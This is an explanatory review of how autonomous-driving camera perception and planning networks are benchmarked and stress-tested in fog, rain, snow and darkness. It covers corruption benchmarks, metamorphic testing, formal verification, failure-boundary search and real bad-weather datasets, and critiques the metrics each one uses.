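Many driving systems combine images from several cameras into a single map seen from above, called a bird's-eye view, and place three-dimensional boxes on it. Researchers usually test these systems on corrupted versions of nuScenes, a dataset recorded with six cameras. More than one of these versions is called nuScenes-C, so two papers that report a nuScenes-C score may have used different tests. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses a version with eight corruptions, including fog and snow but not rain. *GraphWorld* (2026) uses one with 27 corruptions, including fog, snow and rain.

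The 2024 benchmark covers 30 bird's-eye-view models. Those with high scores on clean images generally did well on damaged images too, but models with similar clean scores often differed sharply in a particular condition. For example, a version of PETR did well in snow, while a version of BEVerse retained only 12 per cent of its strong clean score in the dark.

Snow causes camera-only detectors the most trouble in the results that *MambaFusion* (2026) compiles for three kinds of weather:

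| mAP | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-only detector 1 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 |
| Camera-only detector 2 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 |

Systems that combined cameras with lidar scored between 53 and 67 in the same snow test. The second camera-only detector averaged 21 across the three conditions, but its score in snow was far lower.

Random noise can do similar harm. In *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection*, Chung, An and colleagues (2026) tested Fast-BEV, a detector built for speed, under seven kinds of image damage in 17 settings. Its mAP was 0.277 on clean images and 0.017 under severe noise, and it placed boxes wrongly in heavy fog. Their new training method raised the nuScenes detection score under severe noise from 0.077 to 0.103. They correctly describe this as a 33.8 per cent improvement, but the detector was still nearly useless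 in that condition. Percentage gains from a very low starting point should be reported with the original scores.

### End-to-end driving

An end-to-end system turns camera images into a planned path, so researchers score the path itself. They usually report trajectory error and collision rate. Trajectory error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. Collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit another road user in the recording.

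*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, November 2026) reports such scores for six models on nuScenes. It uses the fog and snow filters that Michaelis and colleagues released, set to the highest severity. The table leaves out SparseDrive, whose clean scores Fang and colleagues calculated differently. The scores are for the original models, without the paper's method for adapting them to bad conditions.

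| Model | Error, clean | Error, fog | Error, snow | Collisions, clean | Collisions, fog | Collisions, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m | 5.77 m | 7.69 m | 1.61% | 5.38% | 6.58% |
| UniAD | 0.94 m | 1.03 m | 1.18 m | 0.29% | 0.32% | 0.97% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 m | 0.63 m | 0.97 m | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.44% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m | 0.62 m | 1.03 m | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.40% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m | 0.64 m | 0.64 m | 0.18% | 0.36% | 0.53% |

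The newer models cope far better than ST-P3, the oldest of the five, and most of them change little in fog. Snow, however, raises collision rates to three to six times those in clean images. CoIRL-AD's collision rate triples in snow while its trajectory error barely changes, so reporting only the trajectory error would hide the problem.

Both measures have limits in bad weather. The human drivers drove at clear-weather speeds, so a model that sensibly slowed down in artificial fog would get a larger trajectory error. The planned paths also had no effect on the recorded traffic, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would recover from a mistake or make it worse. The collision counts are also small, since 0.07 per cent of the 6,019 frames in the standard nuScenes validation set is about four frames.

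SparseDrive's results show how much depends on the choice of filter. Fang and colleagues measured its collision rate at 0.12 per cent in fog and 0.49 per cent in snow. *GraphWorld*, which also used nuScenes scenes but a different set of corruptions, reports 0.36 per cent in fog and 0.30 per cent in snow for the same model. Small differences in scoring could shift all the numbers, but they are unlikely to explain why snow was worse in the first test and fog in the second. More likely, the two tests used different amounts of fog and snow.

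*GraphWorld*'s own model had a collision rate of 0.16 or 0.17 per cent in snow, rain and fog, about twice its clean rate of 0.08 per cent. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests driving models built on vision-language models and reports results separately for each corruption and severity. At medium severity, the camera-only version of its own model had collision rates of 0.22 per cent in snow, 0.23 in rain and 0.24 in fog. The paper also counts how often a model fails to produce a usable path, which neither of the usual scores measures.

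### What a single average leaves out

Averaging over unrelated corruptions gives each kind of weather little weight. Fog is one of 15 corruptions in mPC, so if a detector's AP in fog fell from 20 to 0, its mPC would drop by only 1.3 points. A gain of 7 points on each of the three kinds of noise would more than offset that drop, and the detector would move up the ranking despite an AP of 0 in fog. Such a trade-off is plausible, since Yin and colleagues found that training image classifiers with noise made them better on noisy images and worse on foggy ones.

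Mahin and colleagues provide an example with real photographs. They trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them on ACDC's images of fog, rain, snow and night. YOLO11m had the best average score in these conditions, 0.51, against 0.45 for Faster R-CNN. But Faster R-CNN kept more of its clear-weather score, 80 per cent against 75. The 75 per cent for YOLO11m combines no loss in fog, about 24 per cent in both rain and snow, and 54 per cent at night. (The clear images came from another dataset, so the weather is not the only difference between them.)

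mPC also averages over severities, which gives the mildest and most severe settings equal weight, although drivers don't encounter them equally often. Because the severity levels have no physical units, a safety engineer can't use them to decide when a car should slow down or hand over control. Averaging over severities is still common. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) averages its results for each corruption over severities 1 to 5, so a reader can't tell whether a detector declined gradually or failed suddenly at level 4.

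AP can stay the same even when a car starts missing objects, because it depends on the order of the confidence scores and not on their size. If fog halves the confidence of every box, AP doesn't change. But if the car discards boxes below 0.5, a vehicle that scored 0.8 in clear air now scores 0.4, and the planner doesn't receive it. A test for a particular car should therefore also count missed and false objects at the threshold that car uses.

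Reporting the worst case solves some of these problems, but only if the range of conditions is sensible. The detectors in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* all had worst-case scores so low that it was hard to compare them. A more useful figure is the lowest score within the weather a system is meant to handle. Here are two more invented networks, tested in fog:

| Visibility | 600 m | 300 m | 150 m | 75 m | Mean | Lowest |
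|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network C, AP | 34 | 30 | 24 | 12 | 25 | 12 |
| Network D, AP | 29 | 27 | 24 | 20 | 25 | 20 |

C and D have the same mean score. If the car stops driving itself when visibility falls below 300 metres, C is the better choice because its lowest score at 300 metres or above is 30, against 27 for D. If the car has to keep driving itself at 75 metres, D is clearly better.

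## Searching for the weather in which a network fails

The comparison of networks C and D used only four visibilities. Either network could still fail at a visibility between two of them, or in a mixture of fog and darkness that nobody tried. Researchers have therefore developed tests that search for failures instead of averaging over a fixed list of settings.

### Same road, same steering

Metamorphic testing checks whether two outputs of a program agree, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a program gives sin(−0.7) as the negative of sin(0.7). Rain doesn't move the road, so a driving network should give nearly the same output for a clear image and for a copy with added rain, and the copy needs no new labels.

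Early research applied this idea to networks that turn camera images directly into a steering angle. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested three networks that had done well in a public contest run by the online school Udacity. They added fog and rain with Photoshop filters and counted an error whenever

(θ_h − θ_w)² > λ·MSE

Here θ_h is the human-labelled angle for the original image, θ_w is the network's angle for the edited copy, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unedited images. λ sets the tolerance, since a car can usually steer at slightly different angles without danger. Angles are scaled so that −1 to 1 covers 25 degrees to each side. For a network with an MSE of 0.06, λ = 5 therefore permits an error of about 14 degrees.

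| Tolerance λ | Errors in fog | Errors in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 |

The number of "errors" in rain depends almost entirely on the tolerance. Error counts also differ greatly between networks. At λ = 5, one network produced 4,112 of the 4,448 errors in fog, and another produced 650 of the 741 in rain.

Tian and colleagues also searched for harmful combinations of simpler changes, such as blur and rotation. Their search kept any image that activated neurons that earlier images had not. The share of active neurons correlated strongly with the steering angle in only one of the three networks (0.78, against about −0.1 in the other two), so it may not be a reliable way to find failures.

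The rule can raise false alarms. Tian and colleagues checked by hand the 6,339 errors of all kinds reported at λ = 5 and judged the steering safe in only 130 (2 per cent), including 34 in fog and 23 in rain. Unrealistic images can cause another kind of false alarm. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that the fog looked like smoke mixed into a dimmed photograph and the rain like lines drawn on top. An error might therefore come from the filter and be weak evidence of how the network drives in real rain.

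Zhang and colleagues instead trained an image-to-image network on frames from two online videos, one of heavy snow and one of hard rain, and used it to edit sunny driving footage. They compared the steering angles for each original frame and its edited version, without any human label, and counted the frames where the angles differed by more than a set amount.

| Steering network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
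|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's count in rain is the same at both limits, so all 5,279 of those frames changed its steering by more than 40 degrees. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. The editing may also contribute, because Autumn uses optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, and editing each frame separately can add motion that wasn't in the original video.

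Consistency is also a weak standard. A network that always steers straight ahead passes every test of this kind, and a detector that misses the same pedestrian in both images also passes. The standard doesn't suit every output either. A careful driver steers the same path in snow but slows down, so a network that controls speed should slow down too. The comparison is fair only if the edit leaves the road and the traffic unchanged.

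Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, went a step further and trained a fog generator to disturb the steering. Its training minimised

(1 − α)·L + α·(θ − |N(foggy) − N(clear)|)

L measures how poorly the picture passes for a real foggy photograph, N is the steering network, θ is the smallest deviation the researchers wanted, and α sets the balance between the two aims. The resulting fog changed the steering angle by almost 1 radian (about 60 degrees) on average.

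Because θ is a constant, the formula as written keeps rewarding larger deviations even past the target. It also doesn't set a visibility or make the fog thicken with distance. The generator may have found patterns that look like fog but work by exploiting one particular network, which would make the result closer to an attack than to a weather test.

### The first failure as weather thickens

A more controlled search keeps the type of weather fixed and raises its intensity until the network fails. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, did this for four detectors on 100 images, 60 of them from dashboard cameras. They increased each effect in steps of 2.5 per cent of its maximum until the detector changed an object's class or moved its box too far from its position in the clear image. The intensity at that point is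 called the first-failure intensity, and its average over all images is the detector's score.

In fog, YOLOv5s first failed at an average of 59 per cent, the much newer YOLOv11s at 61 per cent and Faster R-CNN at 70 per cent. In snow, YOLOv11s failed earlier than YOLOv5s, at 15 per cent compared with 19. Across seven weather and lighting effects, Faster R-CNN averaged 72 per cent and the other three detectors between 40 and 44.

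Pettersen and Zhu treat 70 per cent fog as the point above which it is dangerous to rely on Faster R-CNN. This figure is an average, which makes it a poor safety limit because many images fail well before it. For one of the detectors, the fog strength at first failure had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The strength at which the first few per cent of images fail would be a safer limit.

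The score also depends only on the best-recognised object in each image, so a detector that still finds the van in front passes even if it no longer detects a pedestrian further away. The researchers acknowledge this simplification. They also acknowledge that a fog strength of 70 per cent means little until someone converts it to a visibility in metres.

The filters themselves caused some of the failures. With snow, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply at the first step, then rose as the snow got heavier. Real snowfall wouldn't have this effect, so the low snow scores probably come partly from an abrupt change the software makes at the first step.

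Testing every step takes 40 runs per image. A binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle of the range and keeps the half where the network goes from working to failing, would need only five or six. But it works reliably only if a network that has started to fail keeps failing as the weather gets worse, and Pettersen and Zhu didn't know whether detectors behave that way.

### Proofs that cover every strength

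At least one image classifier doesn't. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, added uniform haze to small photographs by mixing each pixel with a fixed haze colour:

x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C

This is the fog equation with the same transmission, 1 − ε, at every distance. For one picture of a truck, a binary search put the first failure at ε = 0.365. The search tested 0.5, where the network was wrong, and 0.25, where it was right, so it tested nothing below 0.25. But the network misclassified the truck as a car at 0.072, 0.10 and 0.15, then classified it correctly again at 0.18.

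Paterson and colleagues found the earlier failure by formal verification, which uses mathematics to cover a whole range of inputs at once. Their networks only multiply by fixed weights, add, and replace negative values with zero (an operation called ReLU). The question of whether haze up to strength p can cause a mistake can therefore be written as a list of conditions:

- ε lies between 0 and p
- each pixel follows the haze formula
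- the outputs follow from the pixels through the network's weights
- some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one

A program called a solver then looks for a value of ε that meets all four. If it finds one, the network fails at that value. If it shows that none exists, the network is right for every strength up to p, including those nobody tested.

Such a proof holds for one image, one network and one formula for haze. Paterson and colleagues obtained proofs only for their smallest networks, which classified 82 and 85 per cent of clear speed-sign images correctly. They tested their convolutional networks, which reached 98 to 99 per cent, without proofs. In all 30 speed-sign images they checked by proof, testing had found the same first failure, so a hidden gap like the truck's may be uncommon.

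A faster technique, bound propagation, works on larger networks. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. This range can be too wide. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, anywhere from 0 to 6, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but a calculation that treats the neurons separately gives a range from −6 to 6. The network is therefore safe if the calculated range stays within the safe limit, but it may also be safe if the range exceeds that limit.

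Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied this technique to four networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs. The networks steered a car at 32 km/h along a highway and a city road in the CARLA simulator. At each of many positions, the researchers rendered a clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun, then bounded the steering for every blend of the two:

x(s) = clear + s·(bad − clear), with s from 0 to 1

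They derived the safe limit on steering error from the car's movement. A constant steering error δ, in radians, moves a car with speed v and wheelbase L sideways by v²T²δ/(2L) in time T. The car had 67 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane. With T set to 1.85 seconds, based on highway drives, the largest safe error is 0.84 degrees. They compared this limit with the error averaged along the route, because a brief error in one direction followed by one in the other hardly moves the car.

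On the highway, the calculation agreed with simulated drives in all six cases with fog, night or low sun. Results on the city road were less consistent. For the network trained only in clear weather, the average steering error was 0.69 times the limit in full fog but 1.01 times the limit at s = 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the limit at full strength but 1.87 times at s = 0.60. If the calculation had covered only full-strength images, this network would have passed in both fog and low sun.

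The car left its lane in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the failures at intermediate strengths, but they drove the car with the conditions at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit. A more plausible cause is the view from a car that has begun to drift, since the calculation included no such images.

By contrast, the network trained in all four conditions drove safely on the city road in fog and at night but got no certificate for either, because the calculation let the strength of the fog or darkness change freely from one position to the next. In the worst pattern of changes, the error reached about 1.2 times the limit. Real fog comes in banks, but it can't form every pattern the calculation allows.

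Blending a clear image with a foggy one reduces contrast differently from thinner fog. At s = 0.5, every object keeps at least half its contrast, however far away it is. If the full fog has β = 0.06 per metre, the blend keeps 77 per cent of the contrast at 10 metres, as real fog with β = 0.026 would. At 50 metres it keeps 52 per cent, which corresponds to β = 0.013. No uniform fog matches the blend at both distances, so a certificate for the blends doesn't cover every density of real fog.

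The researchers had first tried the fog equation itself. It reproduced CARLA's foggy images fairly well, but it affected the network far more than the simulator's own fog did. Two kinds of artificial fog can look alike and still affect a network differently. The researchers left out rain because CARLA draws it partly at random, so two images can't define its whole range.

Network size is the main obstacle to wider use. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes that perception networks have millions or billions of parameters, while verification works only for networks of modest size. The steering networks also output a single number, whereas a detector outputs hundreds of boxes.

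### Combinations of weather in a simulator

Fog may do little harm by day and a great deal after sunset, and a search that varies only the fog can't reveal this. A sensitivity analysis varies several conditions together and measures which of them affect the result most. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues ran one in the CARLA simulator for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). They drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 48 km/h (30 mph) and tested whether five detectors could find the sign.

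The first set of scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four views of the sign, one clear and three with a different object interfering with it. That gives 3⁵ × 4, or 972, scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction.

The pass mark depends on the distance the car needs to stop. For a speed s in km/h, a reaction time r in seconds and a friction coefficient f, the stopping distance in metres is

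s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

With a one-second reaction time on dry asphalt (f = 0.75), this is about 26 metres. The detectors pass if their average confidence reaches 0.75 before the car is that close to the sign and stays at or above 0.75 afterwards. This is fairly strict, because if four detectors report 0.9 and the fifth detects nothing, the average is 0.72 and they fail.

Fog and a low sun did the most harm, and the effect grew with distance from the sign. The confidence of YOLOv8, one of the five, fell as fog thickened at all four levels of obstruction. Its results varied most when the thickest fog in the first set was combined with a sun 10 degrees below the horizon. Perception also got worse in difficult conditions in a few tests with a real car, but these were too limited to confirm the ranking.

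The criterion reflects a driving decision much more closely than an average precision score does, but Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road distance in every scenario. By their formula, the car needs almost 51 metres to stop on a wet road with f = 0.25. A detector that recognises the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain would pass, even though the car could not stop in time.

The researchers also use disagreement among the detectors as evidence of failure. Disagreement isn't enough on its own, because all five detectors also agree when they all miss the sign.

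### Learning a detector's capability boundary

Testing a full grid takes a lot of computation when a detector must run on thousands of images for each setting. ALONSO, a method that Li and colleagues introduced in November 2026, selects which settings to test. It estimates a detector's capability boundary, which separates the weather settings where the detector meets a required score from those where it doesn't.

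Li and colleagues edited all 7,481 labelled KITTI images with fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground. Each effect has nine strengths from 0 to 1. Up to three effects can be combined, but never rain with falling snow, so there are 4,201 settings. Fog of strength s has β = 0.06·s per metre, so strength 1 means a visibility of 50 metres and strength 0.5 means 100 metres. The other four scales have no such conversion.

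They tested three detectors without retraining them and required an F1 of 0.65 for vehicles. They chose this value because it was the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three reached on the clear images, so it isn't a safety standard. A detector with a precision of 90 per cent can reach an F1 of 0.65 while missing almost half the vehicles.

The best detector in clear weather is not always the best in bad weather. The table shows the scores with fog at 0.5 and low light at its maximum:

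| Detector | F1, clear | F1, fog and darkness | Loss | Meets 0.65? | Settings met, of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 0.139 | No | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 0.071 | Yes | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 0.032 | Yes | 489 |

YOLO11s has the highest score in clear weather but is the only detector that fails in this condition. Its score drops more than four times as much as that of RT-DETR-L, which started closest to the limit. An engineer who chose by clear-weather score would therefore pick the wrong detector for this condition.

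The example is unusual, though, because YOLO11s meets the requirement in far more settings than either of the other networks. It passes where Faster R-CNN fails in 769 settings, and the reverse is true in 28. In the example, YOLO11s misses the requirement by only 0.007.

### How ALONSO chooses what to test

ALONSO estimates the scores it hasn't measured with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar scores. For each untested setting, the model provides an expected F1, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which is generally larger further from the measured settings. The probability that the detector meets the requirement is then

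p = Φ((μ − 0.65)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity p(1 − p) measures doubt about the verdict. It is 0.25 when p is one half and close to zero when the answer is nearly certain. ALONSO adds it up over all untested settings and picks the next test that should reduce the total most, averaging over the results the test might give. To save time, it considers only the eight settings closest to the limit in relation to their uncertainty and the eight with the largest uncertainty.

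One run for YOLO11s, with 81 combinations of fog and low light, illustrates the rule. After seven measurements, the model's predicted F1 at fog 0.5 and low light 0.875 was 0.658, with a standard deviation of 0.078, so p was 0.54. Testing that setting was expected to remove 0.25 of doubt there and 1.28 across the other untested settings. The total of 1.53 was the highest, just above the next setting's 1.50.

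The measured score was 0.643, a fail. Seven tests later, ALONSO tested fog 0.375 at the same light level, and the measured score was 0.668, a pass. A straight line between the two results puts the boundary at fog 0.465, or a visibility of about 107 metres.

ALONSO stops when at most 10 per cent of the grid's settings are unclear three times in a row. An untested setting is unclear if the model's 90 per cent interval for it includes 0.65. Three effects with nine strengths each give 729 settings. In grids with both passes and failures, ALONSO stopped after testing 69.3 settings on average. Each test covers all 7,481 images, so this saves about 4.9 million image evaluations per grid compared with testing every setting.

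To check the result, Li and colleagues measured the remaining settings too. In 188 of 190 runs, ALONSO misclassified at most 5 per cent of the true failures and at most 5 per cent of the true passes. In each of the other two, it missed one failing setting, out of only six in one run and thirteen in the other. A small region of failing settings is easy to miss with so few tests.

Choosing settings at random met the same accuracy targets in only 44 runs. HiddenGems, an earlier search method, met them in 181 runs, with an average of 77.6 tests. Most of the improvement over random choice therefore comes from searching near the boundary, and ALONSO's rule adds a smaller amount.

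### Other detectors, other roads and real weather

A boundary learned for one detector is of little use for another. In a separate comparison with a fixed sampling schedule, predictions from a detector's own measurements were wrong for 0.95 per cent of settings. Predictions from another detector's boundary were wrong for 34.5 per cent, or 12.3 per cent after correcting for the difference in overall score. The detectors therefore differ in how they respond to each kind of weather as well as in how good they are, so a new detector needs its own tests.

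The boundary also depends on the scene. In three consecutive KITTI images with light fog and slightly reduced light, YOLO11s found two of the four vehicles, then one, then two again, without false detections. Its F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.40 and returned to 0.67, crossing the limit twice although the weather settings hadn't changed.

ALONSO can predict the boundary for a new image from its clear version and similar images already measured on the same drive. These predictions were right for 77.8 per cent of weather settings, and for 82.0 per cent after four tests on the new image. Even then, ALONSO predicted that the detector would work in 16 per cent of the settings in which it failed.

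Most of the new images had near neighbours among the measured ones. When Li and colleagues withheld a whole stretch of road, copying the verdicts for the most similar measured image gave an error rate of 38.7 per cent, slightly higher than the 37.8 per cent from using the average for the drive. Visual similarity therefore gave no advantage even on an unmeasured part of a known drive.

All these error rates compare predictions from edited images with measurements on other edited images. They show that ALONSO can find where a detector fails in this artificial weather, but they don't establish that it fails at the same point on a real road. Real fog at dusk comes with headlights, glowing lamps and perhaps a wet windscreen, so the boundary that ALONSO put at 107 metres could be at a different distance.

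The choice of fog model alone might move the boundary. ALONSO's fog fades with distance by the same exponential law as the fog equation. The steering network of Ghalan and colleagues reacted much more strongly to fog from that equation than to CARLA's fog. Li and colleagues leave open whether their boundaries hold in natural weather on a new route.

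## Testing in real bad weather

ALONSO put the limit for YOLO11s at a visibility of about 107 metres, but tested it in artificial fog. Photographs of real fog, rain and snow leave no doubt that the weather is realistic. But traffic never repeats itself, so testers can't compare exactly the same street scene in clear and bad weather. Each way of gathering real test data deals with this problem differently.

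| Design | What stays the same | Is the intensity known? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings, sorted by weather | Usually the camera | Rarely | Places and traffic differ between conditions |
| Repeated drives past the same places | Roads and buildings | Rarely | Traffic and season change |
| Fog or rain chamber | The whole scene | Yes | Few scenes, all at short range |
| Test track with sprayed water | Road, target and speed | Partly | Spray and daylight differ from those in natural rain |

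### Recordings sorted by weather

The simplest method is to record a lot of driving and pick out the bad weather afterwards, but this yields few bad-weather images. *ACDC* found only 1,346 images of fog, rain, snow or night among the 10,000 BDD100K images that have pixel labels.

Driving where bad weather is likely captures more of it. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019. They recorded 1.4 million frames and labelled about one in a hundred with bounding boxes. The labelled frames included about 5,500 in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog and 4,000 in snow or rain.

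Annotators sorted the fog by eye, calling it light when visibility was below 1 kilometre and dense when it was below 100 metres. An object 50 metres away keeps 19 per cent of its contrast at a visibility of 90 metres and less than 1 per cent at 25 metres, yet both count as dense fog. The car's weather station recorded temperature, wind and humidity, none of which measures visibility.

Bijelic and colleagues trained a network only on clear-weather recordings from a camera, lidar, radar and an infrared camera with its own flash. In hard scenes, its average precision (AP) was more than 8 points higher than that of earlier systems that combined sensors. The lead held in clear weather as well as in fog and snow, so it reflects a better network overall and provides little evidence about how weather affects a camera.

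### The same road in clear and bad weather

ACDC has 4,006 bad-condition images, split about equally between fog, rain, snow and night. Each has a partner photograph of the same place in normal conditions, and 1,503 of these normal-condition photographs have pixel labels too. Researchers usually train on 1,600 of the bad-condition images, tune on 406 and test on 2,000.

Labelled clear-weather partners let testers score a network on the same streets in both conditions. If it does badly even on the clear partners, the cause is the camera or the place, not the weather. The pairs match roads and buildings but not vehicles, which can change between visits, as Li and colleagues point out in their work on ALONSO. The camera was also behind the windscreen for fog, rain and snow but not for night, so only the first three conditions include the effects of the glass.

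Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, applied the same idea to fog alone. Their dataset has more than 40 minutes (about 34,000 frames) of driving in real fog, plus recordings of the same routes in overcast weather. Overcast weather is a good match because, as in fog, there are no sharp shadows.

*CATS-V2V* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has the most systematic design. Two cars, each with seven cameras and a lidar, drove past ten places ten times, in conditions that included rain, snow and fog by day, rain and snow at night, and low sun. The dataset has 100 clips of 30 seconds each and 1.26 million images. Because each place has only one clip per condition, an unusually busy half-minute could be mistaken for an effect of the weather. Averaging over the ten places reduces this problem. The first release did not include full benchmark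 scores.

### Labelling what is barely visible

Annotators can't reliably label a dark or snowy photograph if they can't tell where the road ends. ACDC's annotators therefore worked in two stages. They first labelled what they could recognise in the bad-weather image, then used the matching clear image to fill in areas they couldn't identify, such as a stretch of road. A separate mask records which pixels were unclear.

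The matching clear-weather photograph is little help in labelling anything that moves, because it was taken on another day and won't show the same pedestrian who is hidden by the fog. The labels probably leave out some road users whom neither the annotator nor the network could see. The score doesn't count these as misses, so it may be too high in the worst conditions.

Other sensors can fill part of this gap. The boxes in CATS-V2V are three-dimensional, and the two cars' lidar scans share one coordinate system, so one car's scan may show an object hidden from the other. But fog also reduces lidar's range, to 25 metres or less when visibility is below 50 metres, according to Bijelic and colleagues.

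Scoring can also allow for unclear pixels. ACDC includes a task in which the network outputs a confidence value for every pixel as well as a class. Pixels below a confidence threshold count as "invalid", meaning that the network declines to classify them. The score is then an extended version of IoU:

UIoU = (TP + TI)/(TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

TI is the number of unclear pixels that the network correctly marks as invalid, and FI is the number of clear pixels it wrongly marks as invalid. Suppose 100 pixels show a person at night, and 40 of them are too dark to identify. A network that labels the other 60 correctly but labels these 40 "building" has a UIoU of 0.6. If it marks the 40 as invalid, it scores 1. If it also marks 20 of the clear pixels as invalid, the score drops to 0.8, so a network can't score well by marking every pixel as invalid. The published score averages UIoU over many thresholds.

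DeepLabv3+, a common segmentation network, scored 70.0 on ACDC when the researchers set its confidence to 100 per cent everywhere. The score fell to 67.8 with the network's own confidence values and rose to 73.3 with the annotators' mask, so the network's confidence was a poor guide to which parts of the image were unclear.

### Segmentation networks trained in clear weather

Networks trained only on Cityscapes did badly in the first tests on ACDC. HRNet scored 80.4 per cent mIoU on Cityscapes but 35.3 per cent on ACDC. After training on ACDC, the same design scored 75.0 per cent there. Most of the loss therefore came from unfamiliar images rather than from information the weather destroyed.

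Newer networks have almost closed this gap without any labelled images of bad weather. *Rein++* (2025) and *SoMA* (2024) present ways to adapt a large pretrained network to segmentation by changing only a small share of its weights. The table shows mIoU on ACDC's test images. Cityscapes was the only segmentation training data for every network except the second HRNet.

| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
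|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| RefineNet | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| HGFormer | 69.9 | 52.7 | 72.0 | 68.6 | 67.2 |
| *Rein++* | 76.4 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| *SoMA* | 76.8 | 73.2 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| HRNet, trained on ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

The pretrained network matters more than the method of adapting it. In the *SoMA* experiments, ordinary training of all the weights scored 77.7, only 1.1 points below the new method. Using larger training images made more difference than the choice of method, raising the new method's score from 74.4 to 78.8.

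These networks have probably seen some fog and snow in training, so "trained in clear weather" is also a loose description. They learned the segmentation classes from clear images, but their earlier training used very large general image collections. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, note that such collections contain far fewer images of bad weather than of clear weather. Given the size of the collections, that could still be many images.

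Their own method trains on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled bad-weather images, and reaches 75.7 on ACDC. *LiDSeg* (2026) reports 75.1 for a much smaller network trained with ACDC's labels. A smaller network may suit a car's computer better even if its score is lower.

Results still vary widely between conditions. The network in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) scores 83.7 in fog but 57.9 at night. Scores on ACDC's 406 tuning images can't be compared directly with scores on its 2,000 test images, so small differences between papers may mean nothing.

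The choice of clear-weather dataset matters too. *Unsupervised Collaborative Domain Adaptation for Driving Scene Parsing* (2026) compares three copies of an older network on ACDC, each trained on a different dataset. The copy trained on Mapillary, a varied collection of street photographs, scored 48.8, the Cityscapes copy 42.3 and the BDD100K copy 41.7. The BDD100K copy scored lower than the Cityscapes copy, even though BDD100K contains more bad weather, because it hardly recognised trains (an IoU of 3.9 against 52.3). If trains are excluded, the BDD100K copy leads by about 44 to 42.

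The averages also don't show how each condition affects individual classes. In *ACDC*, separate DeepLabv3+ networks trained for each condition had an IoU for people of 78 in snow and 54 in fog. *ACDC* attributes the low score in fog to faded contrast combined with the small size of distant people. Road and pavement scored lowest in snow, which makes them look alike.

### Detectors trained only on clear days

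Mahin and colleagues tested five detectors on ACDC's real photographs. The detectors were trained on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K to find cars, buses, trucks and people. The clear-weather test used another 3,563 images from BDD100K.

Night did the most harm, costing the detectors between 50 and 63 per cent of their clear-weather AP. Rain cost 19 to 35 per cent, snow 16 to 24 per cent and fog at most 3 per cent. The results for YOLO11m show how much depends on the type of object:

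| Object | AP lost in fog | In rain | In snow | At night | Objects in the night images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1% | 6% | 0% | 22% | 2,000 |
| Person | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% | 829 |
| Bus | 0% | 52% | 58% | 78% | 57 |
| Truck | 0% | 21% | 38% | 91% | 22 |

The overall score gives each of the four classes equal weight. Buses and trucks therefore account for almost three quarters of YOLO11m's drop in score at night, although the images contain only 79 of them. The drop for cars and people is considerably smaller and much better established.

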